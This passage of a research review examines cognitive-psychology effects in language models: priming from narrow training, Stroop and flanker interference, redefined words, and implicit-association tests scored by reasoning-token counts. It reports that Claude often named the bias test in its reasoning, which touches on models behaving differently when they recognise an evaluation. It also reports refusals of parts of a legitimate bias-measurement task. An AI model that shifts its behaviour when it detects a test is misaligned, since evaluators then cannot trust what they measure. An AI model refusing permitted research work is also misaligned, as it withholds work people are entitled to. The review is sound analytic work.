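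The relation held for each of the 12 keywords separately. All 110 texts with a given keyword have the same test openings, so differences between the openings can't produce the relation. It also held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models and with two kinds of surrounding training material. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce it, even when the text made up only one in every 160 training examples.

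A natural explanation is that a surprising word requires a larger change. If training could adjust the keyword's score directly, each step would be proportional to 1 − p, where p is here the keyword's probability, as in the error-driven rule for structural priming. The first step would be almost the same size for p = 0.1 and p = 0.00001. But to reach a probability of 0.9, the log-odds must rise by 4.4 from p = 0.1 and by 13.7 from p = 0.00001, about three times as much.

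If this were the whole explanation, priming should grow together with memorisation. It did in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma. The link was also much weaker in FLAN, a fine-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM 2, so architecture alone can't account for the difference. Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

The experiments show that a model can generalise from a single narrow text to logically unrelated questions, though a colour word spread much less to openings about countries or jobs. The models were small (2 billion parameters for Gemma and 7 billion for Llama) and were tested soon after training. It is unknown whether the effect would survive long training on other text, or whether an instruction to answer truthfully would suppress it. The keywords were concrete nouns and colours, so the results don't establish that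 the effects of narrow training on a kind of conduct, such as deception, would spread in the same way.

### Errors in facts that nobody changed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied the damage to existing knowledge in newer models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking any two that share an entity. They then trained the models on false replacements, such as "the capital of France is Lyon", and tested them on facts up to five links away that the models had previously answered correctly.

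Over about 139,000 such tests, 36 per cent of the answers became wrong. Facts were most vulnerable when their answer was a popular entity, meaning one that many other facts point to. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere. Similar names explain few of the errors. When the two entities had nearly identical names, 64 per cent of answers became wrong, but these cases made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

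This measure is broader than the priming score because it counts every wrong answer, whether or not the model reuses the new word. A model that now answers "Lyon" to several questions would score the same as one that makes as many unrelated mistakes. Sun and colleagues also predict which new texts will spread, whereas Zhang and colleagues predict which old facts the model will get wrong. Rehearsing a small set of popular facts during training reduced these errors.

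### Two ways to limit the spread

Sun and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, which they call stepping stones, rewrites the text to make the keyword less surprising. For example, one text claims a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first says the banana is a bright red-orange instead of yellow, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate word. Training on such versions lowered the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

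This is also the best evidence that the keyword's probability affects the spread, because the rewriting changes the probability and keeps the claim. One weakness is that the researchers chose the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, and extreme cases tend to look milder when measured again. That can't explain the whole drop, though, because plain rewrites and added consequences lowered the score less. Another weakness is that the rewriting moves some of the surprise to "red-orange", which the priming score doesn't count. If the model now describes sand as red-orange, the score would miss that error.

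The second remedy is to undo the largest 8 per cent of the changes that training made to the model's parameters and keep the rest. The researchers found it by accident; the usual practice is to keep the largest changes and discard the small ones. The priming score fell by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama. Memorisation stayed largely intact, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Undoing only 4 per cent had a mild effect. It is not known why the largest changes contribute so much to priming and so little to learning the text.

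### Changing the input or changing the weights

A model assigns a word the probability P(word | text; θ), where θ stands for all the model's weights. A prime in the context changes the text but not θ, so its effect ends with the conversation. Training changes θ but not the test text, so its effect is present in every conversation with that copy of the model.

Sun and colleagues compared priming in context with priming through training by placing each Outlandish text in the prompt of a small PaLM 2 model. The relation between the keyword's probability and priming became much weaker, though it remained for some keywords, such as "electrician". This result fits poorly with the idea that reading a prompt works like a hidden round of training, which should have produced a similar relation. But the comparison is confounded, because the prompt included statements that the story was true and that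 strange consequences followed from it. The model may also have been too small, since only larger models showed the inverse frequency effect in sentence structure.

People also show a short-lived and a long-lived kind of priming. *The Interdependence of Long- and Short-Term Components in Unmasked Repetition Priming* gives an equation that Elinor McKone fitted to the benefit of seeing a word again after L other items, in milliseconds:

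P = 93.5 e^(−0.63L) + 49.1.

The benefit is about 143 milliseconds for an immediate repetition and 53 milliseconds after five items. By then the short-lived part of the benefit has almost disappeared, leaving a stable effect that other researchers have followed over months.

Priming in a model's context resembles short-lived priming in people in that it leaves no lasting change. Psychologists explain short-lived priming between related words either by activation that lingers for a few seconds or by the prime and target acting together as a cue to memory. The second explanation fits a model better, because a model has access to both words at once. But a base model's priming didn't fade over 15 intervening words, and it stops completely when the context is cleared.

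Training looks more like long-lived priming. Word-meaning priming in people lasts at least 20 to 40 minutes and sometimes hours, and computer simulations reproduce it with small changes in the strength of connections. Keller, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *No Effects of Predictability on Word-Meaning Priming and Incidental Memory*, set out a rival account, in which people store a memory of the particular sentence and draw on it later. There is some evidence for this account in *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of research on word learning, which reports that the priming survived a two-hour nap or a night's sleep but diminished over the same time awake. If this account is right, long-lived priming in people partly resembles a model using an earlier sentence in its context, even though the human memory is a physical change in the brain.

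Sun and colleagues see a parallel between their main result and the way surprise triggers new memories in mammals. Keller and colleagues looked for such an effect in human word-meaning priming, using sentences with an expected or unexpected final word, such as "riding" or "lifting" a bicycle. In three preregistered experiments, they found no significant effect of predictability. This doesn't rule out the parallel, because they tested whether a sentence changes how people later interpret the same word, not whether the word turns up in answers to other questions. A closer human equivalent of Sun and colleagues' experiment would teach people that joy is vermilion and later ask them the colour of sand.

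## The Stroop task and conflict between instructions and learned habits

In the Stroop task, a person sees a word such as RED printed in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink. People respond more slowly and make more errors when the word and the ink colour conflict than when they match. The task is named after the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop, and the standard reference is Stroop (1935), *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*. The interfering word is part of the item itself, unlike a prime, and the person is told to ignore it.

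People are slower to name a word's ink color when the word spells a different color, which is evidence that they process the word even though the task doesn't require it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that this habit comes from practice, since children who can't yet read show little interference, and the effect grows as reading becomes automatic.

Psychologists often go further and attribute the delay to executive control, the effort of holding back a strong habit in favour of a goal, but this inference is less secure. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* argues that some people show more interference than others mainly because of how they process words and colours, rather than because their control is weaker.

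The delay can also have several sources. *Dissociating task, semantic, and response conflict in cognitive aging* describes stimuli that separate them. People tend to read any word they see, so AREA printed in red can cause a conflict between reading the word and naming its color, while a row of diamonds does not. GRASS in blue adds a conflict of meaning. If "red" is a permitted answer but "pink" is not, RED in blue also adds a conflict between responses, while PINK in yellow does not.

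### What a text version leaves out

*The effect of acute aerobic exercise on inhibitory control in young adults* uses a typical human version of the task. Participants press one of four keys as quickly and accurately as possible, and each word stays on the screen for at most 1.5 seconds. A language model that takes only text can't be shown ink colors, and it has no keys to press or deadline to meet.

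*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 13 psychological tasks in text form, replaces the ink with a written colour label. The model has to report the label and ignore the colour word. In people, the conflict arises because they have had far more practice reading than naming colours. The text version has no time pressure, and both cues are words, so the model has no obvious reason to find one easier to report than the other. An error may only mean that the model reported the wrong one of the two words.

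Hou and colleagues tested 54 models on sequences of trials from an earlier human study and compared the results with those of about 520 people. The figures are percentages.

| | Correct when word and colour agree | Correct when they conflict | Answered with the word when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| People | 97.6 | 92.5 | 4.2 |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37.1 percentage points and people's by 5.1. Most of the models' errors on conflicting trials were the word they were supposed to ignore.

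An average like this doesn't show that the word strongly interferes with a typical model's answers. A model that misinterpreted the task and always reported the word would be right on every matching trial and wrong on every conflicting one. If 20 of the 54 models did this and the other 34 made no errors, the average accuracy gap between matching and conflicting trials would also be 37 points. Hou and colleagues checked that the result holds among the 51 models that scored above chance on matching trials, but they acknowledge that a model can pass this check just by reading the word. Trials with a neutral word such as AREA would help identify models that had misinterpreted the task.

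The excess over people was much smaller in the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more. Conflict lowered their scores by 4.3 points more than it lowered people's, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.1 to 14.2, and only three of the nine had a larger drop than people did. They gave the word as their answer 8.9 points more often than people did, and four of the nine exceeded the human rate. Across all the models, however, the decline in interference as model size increased was not statistically reliable.

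The models all had public weights, ranged from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and came from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Every model counted equally and 45 had fewer than 27 billion parameters, so the average mostly describes small open models. Only three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, wrote out reasoning before answering. The panel therefore doesn't represent the strongest current models, which are closed and usually reason first. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters are a better guide, but none of them wrote out reasoning.

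### Ignoring the letters on either side

The flanker task creates a similar conflict and is easier to put into text. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) told six models to answer "A" if the middle letter of a string was X or C, and "L" if it was B or V. In XXCXX, all the letters map to "A". In BBCBB, the middle letter maps to "A" but its neighbours map to "L".

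Accuracy was nearly perfect when the letters agreed and about 40 to 60 per cent when they conflicted, compared with 93 to 96 per cent in people. Even when a model answered a conflicting item correctly, it tended to give the correct answer a lower probability. The neighbouring letters may have interfered with the models' answers, or the models could have failed to find the middle letter. With two possible answers, a model that cannot find it would still be right about half the time, with low confidence. De Langis and colleagues raise this second possibility, and tokenisation makes it more plausible, because a token may contain several letters.

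The study initially excluded reasoning models because the human task prevents deliberation. Its published version, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), added two. Reasoning improved performance on the flanker task but not on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning.

### When "doctor" means "forest"

A fairer text version of the Stroop task needs a habit that the model has learned from text, such as the usual meaning of a word. Contracts and technical documents often give a familiar word a special meaning, which readers have to apply there without forgetting the ordinary one. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Han-yu Wang (2026) used this kind of redefinition in a Stroop-style experiment, testing eleven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 176 redefined words.

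In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete the phrase "a word related to 'doctor' is". The correct answer under the glossary is "forest", and the competing answer is "hospital", which is related to the usual meaning of "doctor". As with the capital-city questions, the model's preference, S, is the log-odds of the correct answer over the competing one.

In the control prompts, a vague word such as "class" replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question. The two candidate answers stay the same. The interference score is

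Δ = average S(control prompts) − S(conflict prompt),

so a positive score means that the familiar word has weakened the preference for the new answer.

For this item, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters had a preference for "forest" over "hospital" of 8.03 with "doctor" and an average of 16.64 with the control words, in natural logarithms, so the interference is 8.61. "Forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" in the conflict prompt, so counting only how often the model chose "hospital" over "forest" would not reveal the conflict.

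Wang compared four kinds of redefinition. The last column shows how much interference increases for each one-unit increase in the model's preference for the old associate, measured without a redefinition.

| Kind of redefinition | Example and old associate | Mean interference | Share of scores above zero | Extra interference per unit of old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" (tiny) | 1.16 | 70% | 0.03 |
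| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" (hospital) | 3.97 | 92% | 0.20 |
| Another sense or name | "jaguar" means "car" (animal) | 2.66 | 86% | 0.15 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" (sewing) | 2.54 | 84% | 0.19 |

All 11 models had positive average scores, from 1.31 to 2.71. Other things being equal, interference was lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. A stronger old association predicted more interference for every kind except opposites, where the slope was indistinguishable from zero.

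Opposites are the closest match to the original Stroop task, but they produced the least interference, perhaps partly because the prompts were worded differently. Wang asked for "a synonym of" the word in the items with opposites and "a word related to" it in the others, and "hospital" is a very natural completion of "a word related to doctor". The experiment therefore can't show that opposites are easier to redefine.

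Ordinary semantic priming could also explain some of the score. The conflict prompt contains "doctor" twice, which may raise the probability of "hospital" even if the model applies the definition perfectly. The control prompts don't contain "doctor". A further control could mention "doctor" elsewhere in the glossary and then ask about "class". If "hospital" gained as much probability there, the score would measure priming rather than a failure to set the old meaning aside.

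### Whether the old meaning remains

If the definition had fully replaced the old meaning, "doctor" should interfere no more than "class" does. The positive scores suggest that the old association remains active alongside the new meaning. Wang looked for this association in five small models by copying internal states from a control prompt into the matching conflict prompt. These tests used only opposites that had shown interference.

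The copied states came from three positions: the word being defined, the new meaning in the definition, and the word in the question. Recovery is the share of the lost preference that a patch restores, calculated like Che and Li's transferred share, so a value of 1 means the patch removed all the interference. Patching all three positions gave recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06, while the best pair at the same layer gave 0.59 to 0.89.

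Wang then took the state at the new meaning from a different item and kept the other two patches. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, patching in three matching states lowered the old associate's score by 3.72 and barely changed the new answer's. With the mismatched state, the old associate's score fell by 6.02 but the new answer's fell by 8.04, so the model did worse than before patching. Lowering the old answer's score is therefore not enough if the new answer's score falls further. The new answer's score also mattered in the capital-city questions, where later layers favoured Springfield by raising its score rather than lowering Chicago's.

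The patching is weaker evidence about how a model stores the two meanings. In three of the five models, the patch was at the second or third layer, where swapping the states at the two word positions is almost the same as swapping the words. The mismatched state also usually came from an item with a different new answer, so it may have failed because it brought in the wrong word. Wang proposes comparing items with the same new answer. The old association clearly still affects the output, but it is not yet known whether the model represents two separate meanings or one altered meaning that keeps some of the old associations.

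### Real ink in pictures

Vision-language models accept images, so researchers can use coloured words to restore the conflict between reading and seeing. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Bingyang Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 such models on 4,410 tasks. Some tasks used photographs with false labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Models were less accurate under conflict, and the drop was generally smaller for larger models.

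On the hardest conflicts, however, larger models fell below chance while smaller ones stayed at chance. A score below chance means a model consistently follows the misleading cue, so the model must at least have processed it. The researchers compare this with people who have to respond very quickly, and treat a model's size as a counterpart to human processing time. The comparison is loose because a larger model is a different system, possibly with different training, rather than the same system given more time.

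Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, looked for where the competition arises. They began with CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors and selects the caption most similar to the image. On 90 images with conflicting words and colours, CLIP selected the right caption for the word 97.8 per cent of the time, but for the ink only 20 per cent of the time. With scrambled non-words such as GREL in place of the colour words, it selected the right caption for the ink about 78 per cent of the time. The word's meaning or familiar form therefore causes much of the difficulty.

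In CLIP's image vectors, the parts that represent words were about twice as long as those that represent ink colours, and more distinct from one another. Replacing one word's part with another's left the image vector closer to the new word's caption than to the old one's in every case, while the same operation on colours worked in only 37 per cent of cases. The imbalance is therefore present in the image vector before CLIP compares it with any caption. However, CLIP cannot follow an instruction to ignore a word, and a caption about blue ink also contains the word "blue", which CLIP may match with the written word BLUE.

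Qwen2-VL does follow instructions, and its accuracy depended heavily on their wording. It named the ink colour correctly on 60 per cent of conflicting images when asked a short question about it, but on only 31 per cent when a longer prompt told it to ignore the written word. Nine other wordings gave accuracies between 24 and 97 per cent. To reach 97 per cent, the model must have had the colour information, so its failures with other wordings can't all come from a weak representation of colour. Teker and colleagues altered internal vectors only in CLIP, and the six models that generated answers are older ones.

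### Conflict on the previous trial

People usually handle a conflicting trial better if the previous one was also conflicting. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and one explanation is that people exert more control after the first conflict. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu (2025) showed 13 models pictures of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours in order. Twelve of them gave the correct colour of a conflicting second word a higher probability when the first word was also conflicting. The exception, a model with 72 billion parameters, was always right, so it had little room to improve.

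Hu then searched the 4-billion-parameter model InternVL 3.5 for features that were more active after a conflict. Switching off one group of these features in layers 24 and 25 raised the error rate on conflicting second words from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent when the first word matched its ink colour, and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent when it conflicted. Errors on matching second words barely changed. This is causal evidence that the features help the model name the ink colour, but they may not be specific to conflict. On a matching trial, the model can answer correctly by reading the word, which would hide any damage to its ability to name colours.

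The adaptation may also come from understanding the task, as Hu acknowledges. After RED in red ink, the answer "red" is compatible with either reading the word or naming the colour. After RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" shows that the task is to name the colour, and that answer is in the model's context when it reaches the second word. One could test this explanation by starting with a row of blue Xs, which also makes the task clear but contains no conflicting word. If the second answer improved just as much, the adaptation could be explained without assuming that conflict recruits control.

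### Long lists

Patel, Wang and Fan found that models can stop following the instruction as the list of coloured words gets longer. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus news release about their 2026 study, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting words fell from 91 per cent with 5 words to 57 per cent with 10 and 15 per cent with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24 per cent at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, though newer models have since replaced them all.

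The models stayed highly accurate when the words matched their colours, according to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. This is weak evidence that they could see the colours, because reading the words gives the same answers. A list of coloured XXXX strings is a better control, and the models were nearly perfect on it, as Patel told Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. The models could therefore see the colours and keep their place in the list, and only meaningful words caused the collapse. Models that wrote and ran code tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, but it is a good solution for a user who needs the colours.

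### From a measurable pull to a wrong answer

A model can follow an instruction while still being influenced by the habit it contradicts. Whether that influence causes an error depends on how strongly the model would otherwise prefer the correct answer. Suppose this preference is measured as the natural log of the correct answer's probability divided by the habitual answer's, and interference lowers it by 3. A preference of 8 falls to 5, and the correct answer is still about 150 times as probable as the habitual one. A preference of 2 falls to −1, and the habitual answer becomes nearly three times as probable as the correct one. An interference score therefore can't predict errors unless researchers also report the preference that remains.

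Even with both numbers, these short tests don't show how a model behaves during ordinary work. Wang's models chose between two fixed answers immediately after reading a definition. A more realistic test would redefine a word at the start of a long document, have the model write freely, and count how often it uses the ordinary meaning instead. If the words with the highest interference scores and the smallest remaining preferences also produced the most errors, the short test would have some practical value. Researchers would need to repeat this with reasoning models, which may correct such errors before they answer.

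Stroop scores may not predict which models will slip most. *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation* notes that people's scores on the Stroop and flanker tasks do not always correlate, although both tasks are supposed to measure control of attention. In Hou and colleagues' data, Stroop scores correlated with memory for digits at 0.44 across models and only 0.06 across people. A model's Stroop score may therefore partly reflect general ability, so it would be useful for predicting slips only if it did so better than an ordinary capability test.

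It is also unclear whether interference between words is related to habits of behavior, such as agreeing with the user. Interference from social stereotypes varies widely between models. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found clear interference in Claude Sonnet 4 but hardly any in GPT-5. To test for a link, researchers could train copies of one model to have the same habit at different strengths, then instruct them all to do the opposite. They could measure the interference in short prompts, count the lapses over a long task, and check whether the interference predicts the number of lapses.

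## The Implicit Association Test counted in reasoning tokens

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), as in the Stroop task, a learned association can interfere with following a simple rule. In the race version, people sort faces and words with two keys as fast as they can. In one part, White faces and pleasant words share a key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another part, the faces swap keys. The rule always determines the right key, yet most people are faster with the first arrangement. Psychologists call a pairing compatible if it matches a common association and incompatible if it goes against one.

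The score, called D, divides the difference in average response time by the standard deviation of the person's times:

D = (mean time, incompatible − mean time, compatible) / standard deviation.

If someone averages 700 milliseconds on compatible pairings and 820 on incompatible ones, with a standard deviation of 300, D is 0.4. (These numbers are invented.)

*The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, an essay defending the test, reports results from 3.3 million Americans who took the race version online between 2007 and 2020. Sixty-five per cent showed a pro-White association on the test, but only 29 per cent said they preferred White people. Test scores correlated with people's own reports at about 0.3. The essay treats this gap as evidence of a bias that operates largely outside awareness and control.

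### Bias, caution or both

Critics doubt that the gap shows this. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that the test spread through social psychology before anyone had properly validated it. *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020) finds no evidence that the test measures a separate, implicit kind of attitude, or that adding it to self-reports usefully improves predictions.

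Another dispute concerns the response times themselves. In one family of decision models, evidence for each key builds up until one of them has enough. Leaving aside the competition between the keys, the average response time is roughly

RT = t₀ + b / v,

where v is the speed at which evidence builds up, b is the amount a person requires, and t₀ covers seeing the item and moving the hand. Suppose t₀ is 300 milliseconds, b is 100 units and v is 0.25 units per millisecond, which gives 700 milliseconds. If an incompatible pairing slows the evidence to 0.20, the response takes 800 milliseconds. It also takes 800 if the evidence is just as fast but the person requires 125 units, out of caution. The two cases differ in accuracy, because cautious people make fewer errors, so a model fitted to both times and errors can separate them.

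Kyle LaFollette and other psychologists analyzed data from 115,601 people on 39 topics in *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*. Caution explained significantly more of the variance in D, the test's score, than the ease of the decision did alone, and it was the best predictor of the biases people openly reported. People tend to be especially cautious on incompatible pairings, and this raises their scores, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*. LaFollette and Rubez (2023), in *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing*, found that caution distorts scores more on socially sensitive topics. Caution may be a reaction to a stereotype or to the fear of appearing prejudiced, so these results don't make the score meaningless, but they do mean that two people can get the same D for different reasons.

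### Choosing between Ben and Julia

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for language models without measuring time or any substitute for it. Their prompt gives the model two words, such as "Ben" and "Julia", and a shuffled list of others, such as "office" and "wedding". The model has to write one of the two names after each word on the list. If a and b are the two names, and A and B are the sets of words stereotypically linked to them, the score is

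bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1,

where N counts pairings. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

In one example, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for 14 school subjects. It chose "girl" for five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" for five sciences and two humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another example, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for the maximum score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, it chose "not enough info" for 98 per cent of questions that gave too little information to answer.

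GPT-4's pairings also predicted its decisions, such as whether Ben or Julia should lead a workshop on management. Each extra point of bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 made the pairings and then the decisions in the same prompt, so the pairings were in its context and could have primed the decisions.

The test shows which words a model pairs, but not how it chooses them. A model with no other basis for choosing between "Ben" and "Julia" might treat the task as word association, in which the stereotype is the expected answer. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing their scores directly with human IAT scores, and they use "implicit" to mean that the measurement is indirect.

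Models almost certainly contain such associations. *RPAM* (2026) uses a different measure of association and reproduces all ten human IAT associations in its test set. It is harder to establish whether an association makes a task more difficult for a model, as it seems to for people.

### Reasoning tokens in place of milliseconds

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, tried to measure this by the length of the model's written reasoning. A model has no memory of earlier calls, so each prompt contains the entire task. In the test of gender and career, the prompt lists eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words. The model must then always categorise men as related to career and women as related to family in the compatible condition, and do the opposite in the incompatible condition. Finally, the model is given one name,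 such as "Steve", and must choose one of the two categories.

The ten tests contain 323 such names and other items. Each item appeared under both rules in 20 wordings, so Lee and Lai made 12,920 calls to each of the three models they used through an online service: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran two smaller models themselves, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B.

The table gives the effect sizes. Each effect size is the difference in average reasoning tokens divided by the pooled standard deviation, and a positive value means the model used more reasoning tokens under the incompatible rule.

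| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| White and Black Americans' names, first set | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| White and Black Americans' names, second set | 0.64 | 0.21 | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
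| Second set of names, other pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.65 | 0.09 | −0.43 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Men and women, career or family | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.64 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Men and women, mathematics or arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Men and women, science or arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | −0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary or permanent | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
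| Young and old people, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

(The paper prints 0.34 for DeepSeek-R1 on the age test, but its means and standard deviations give 0.46.)

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote significantly more under the incompatible rule in nine of the ten tests. Lee and Lai report an average increase of 53.33 per cent. They apparently pooled all the calls, which gives the most weight to the race tests because these have many names and long traces. The increase ranged from under 1 per cent in the test with illnesses to 142 per cent in the test with instruments and weapons. DeepSeek-R1's effects were smaller. Its traces grew by roughly 30 per cent in the tests with flowers and weapons, 13 to 18 per cent in the gender tests, and 3 to 7 per cent in the race tests.

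Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern for race and gender. In the career test, it averaged 280 tokens under the compatible rule and 213 under the incompatible one. Lee and Lai list the age test among those in which all five models wrote more under the incompatible rule, but Qwen-3's difference was 23 tokens with a standard error of 27, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Refused trials and rounded counts

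Some models refused part of the task, almost always in the race tests. Claude refused 2,756 times (21.3 per cent of calls), gpt-oss-20b 2,418 times (18.7 per cent) and o3-mini 761 times (5.9 per cent), while DeepSeek-R1 refused once and Qwen-3 never. Responses with refusals were much longer, so Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis.

Leaving out refusals keeps them from inflating the averages, but it also changes which trials remain. About 85 per cent of o3-mini's refusals came under the incompatible rule, and when Lee and Lai included them, its effect sizes on race rose from around 0.7 to around 0.8. About 84 per cent of Claude's came under the compatible rule, where it had to link Black Americans' names with unpleasantness. It refused nearly four fifths of those trials, so its average there comes from the remaining fifth. It may have come close to refusing many of these too, and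 so written more.

Lee and Lai report that including refusals made no substantial difference to Claude's results. But including them should nearly double the number of trials, and the intervals around Claude's effect sizes on race stay almost the same width, so the printed values probably still exclude most of the refusals. Claude refused only 13 of the gender trials, so refusals can't explain its reversal on gender.

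OpenAI's service reported o3-mini's reasoning tokens only in multiples of 64. If it rounds up, as Lee and Lai assume, traces of 24 and 63 tokens both count as 64, while a trace of 65 counts as 128. This rounding could affect the two conditions differently if traces in one cluster just above a multiple of 64 and those in the other just below, although Lee and Lai argue that it affects both equally. In the career test, o3-mini's averages were 70 and 99, a difference of less than half a step. The other models' counts are not rounded like this, and DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 all show a difference in the same direction on this test. Their agreement is a better reason to trust the direction of o3-mini's effect than Lee and Lai's argument, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

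### What the extra tokens could mean

Lee and Lai interpret the extra tokens as greater computational effort on information that goes against a stereotype. The human test is only loosely comparable, because its participants press the same key for two categories, such as women and careers, without being told that the two are related. Lee and Lai's prompt states the association as a rule, and the incompatible rule can look like a mistake. A model that has to classify roses as "unpleasant" may use extra tokens to reread the instruction, check that it hasn't swapped the categories, or consider whether the user meant it, even if it has no difficulty applying the rule.

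The compatible rule also lets a model take a shortcut by filing "rose" under "pleasant" without using the rule. People can similarly simplify the compatible part of the human test by sorting everything into good and bad. A neutral rule, such as one that links flowers with even numbers and insects with odd ones, would help show whether the effect comes from the ease of the compatible condition or from a conflict in the incompatible one. If the neutral rule produced traces as long as the incompatible rule does, the ease of the compatible condition would explain the effect.

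All five models wrote more under the incompatible rule in the tests with flowers and weapons. Concern about social bias is unlikely to explain this, because neither test involves social groups. These two tests also produced the largest effects by a wide margin in DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3. The method therefore responds to familiar associations, as the human test does. But a positive score on a gender test need not reflect anything specific to social groups, since any instruction that contradicts a common association might produce one.

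The topic affected o3-mini's token counts more than the pairing did. Under the compatible rule, it averaged 64 tokens in the flower test and 330 in the first race test, about five times as many. The incompatible rule raised the race average to 522, a 58 per cent increase. The longer reasoning about race resembles the extra caution people show on sensitive topics, but o3-mini's traces are hidden, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what it was writing about. Researchers also dispute whether token counts measure necessary work, and Han-yu Wang found that models often write more on questions they get wrong.

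*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* uses a design closer to the shared keys of the human test. The model sees a word such as "salary" and chooses between two combined categories, either "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" or the reversed pair, "Male + Family" and "Female + Career". The prompt contains no rule that men are related to family. The analysis first estimates how often a model gives a valid answer and then how often its valid answers are correct. In the gender and career test, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 9 percentage points less accurate with the reversed pair, while GPT-5's accuracy differed by less than half a point. Each condition had only 80 trials, so the 95 per cent interval for Claude's difference is wide, from 3 to 17 points.

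This matches the usual direction in humans, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token counts on the same topic went the other way. The studies tested different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but accuracy and trace length may not measure the same thing.

### A model that recognises the test

Claude often wrote about the purpose of the task. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared in 1,672 of its traces (16.45 per cent), compared with seven of DeepSeek-R1's and none from gpt-oss-20b or Qwen-3. Lee and Lai argue that recognising a test of bias does not explain why Claude's race traces were longer under the compatible rule, because "IAT" appeared in only 441 traces under that rule and in 1,231 under the incompatible one.

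For the race tests, these raw counts are misleading. The figure of 16.45 per cent excludes refusals, and Claude refused most of the compatible trials. Among the race trials it answered, it named the test in roughly 69 per cent of compatible trials and 47 per cent of incompatible ones. Recognition was therefore more common in the compatible trials, which produced longer traces, as one would expect if recognition contributed to the reversal.

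The gender tests are better evidence for Lee and Lai's conclusion. The test's name appeared in only 2 of about 1,900 Claude traces on these tests, yet the reversal was larger than on race. Claude's reasoning could still have been about stereotypes without using the abbreviation. Lee and Lai checked for this with a topic model, a program that sorts text into themes by the words that occur together. One theme, which contained words such as "bias" and "stereotype", accounted for 88 per cent of Claude's reasoning and less than 4 per cent of the other models'.

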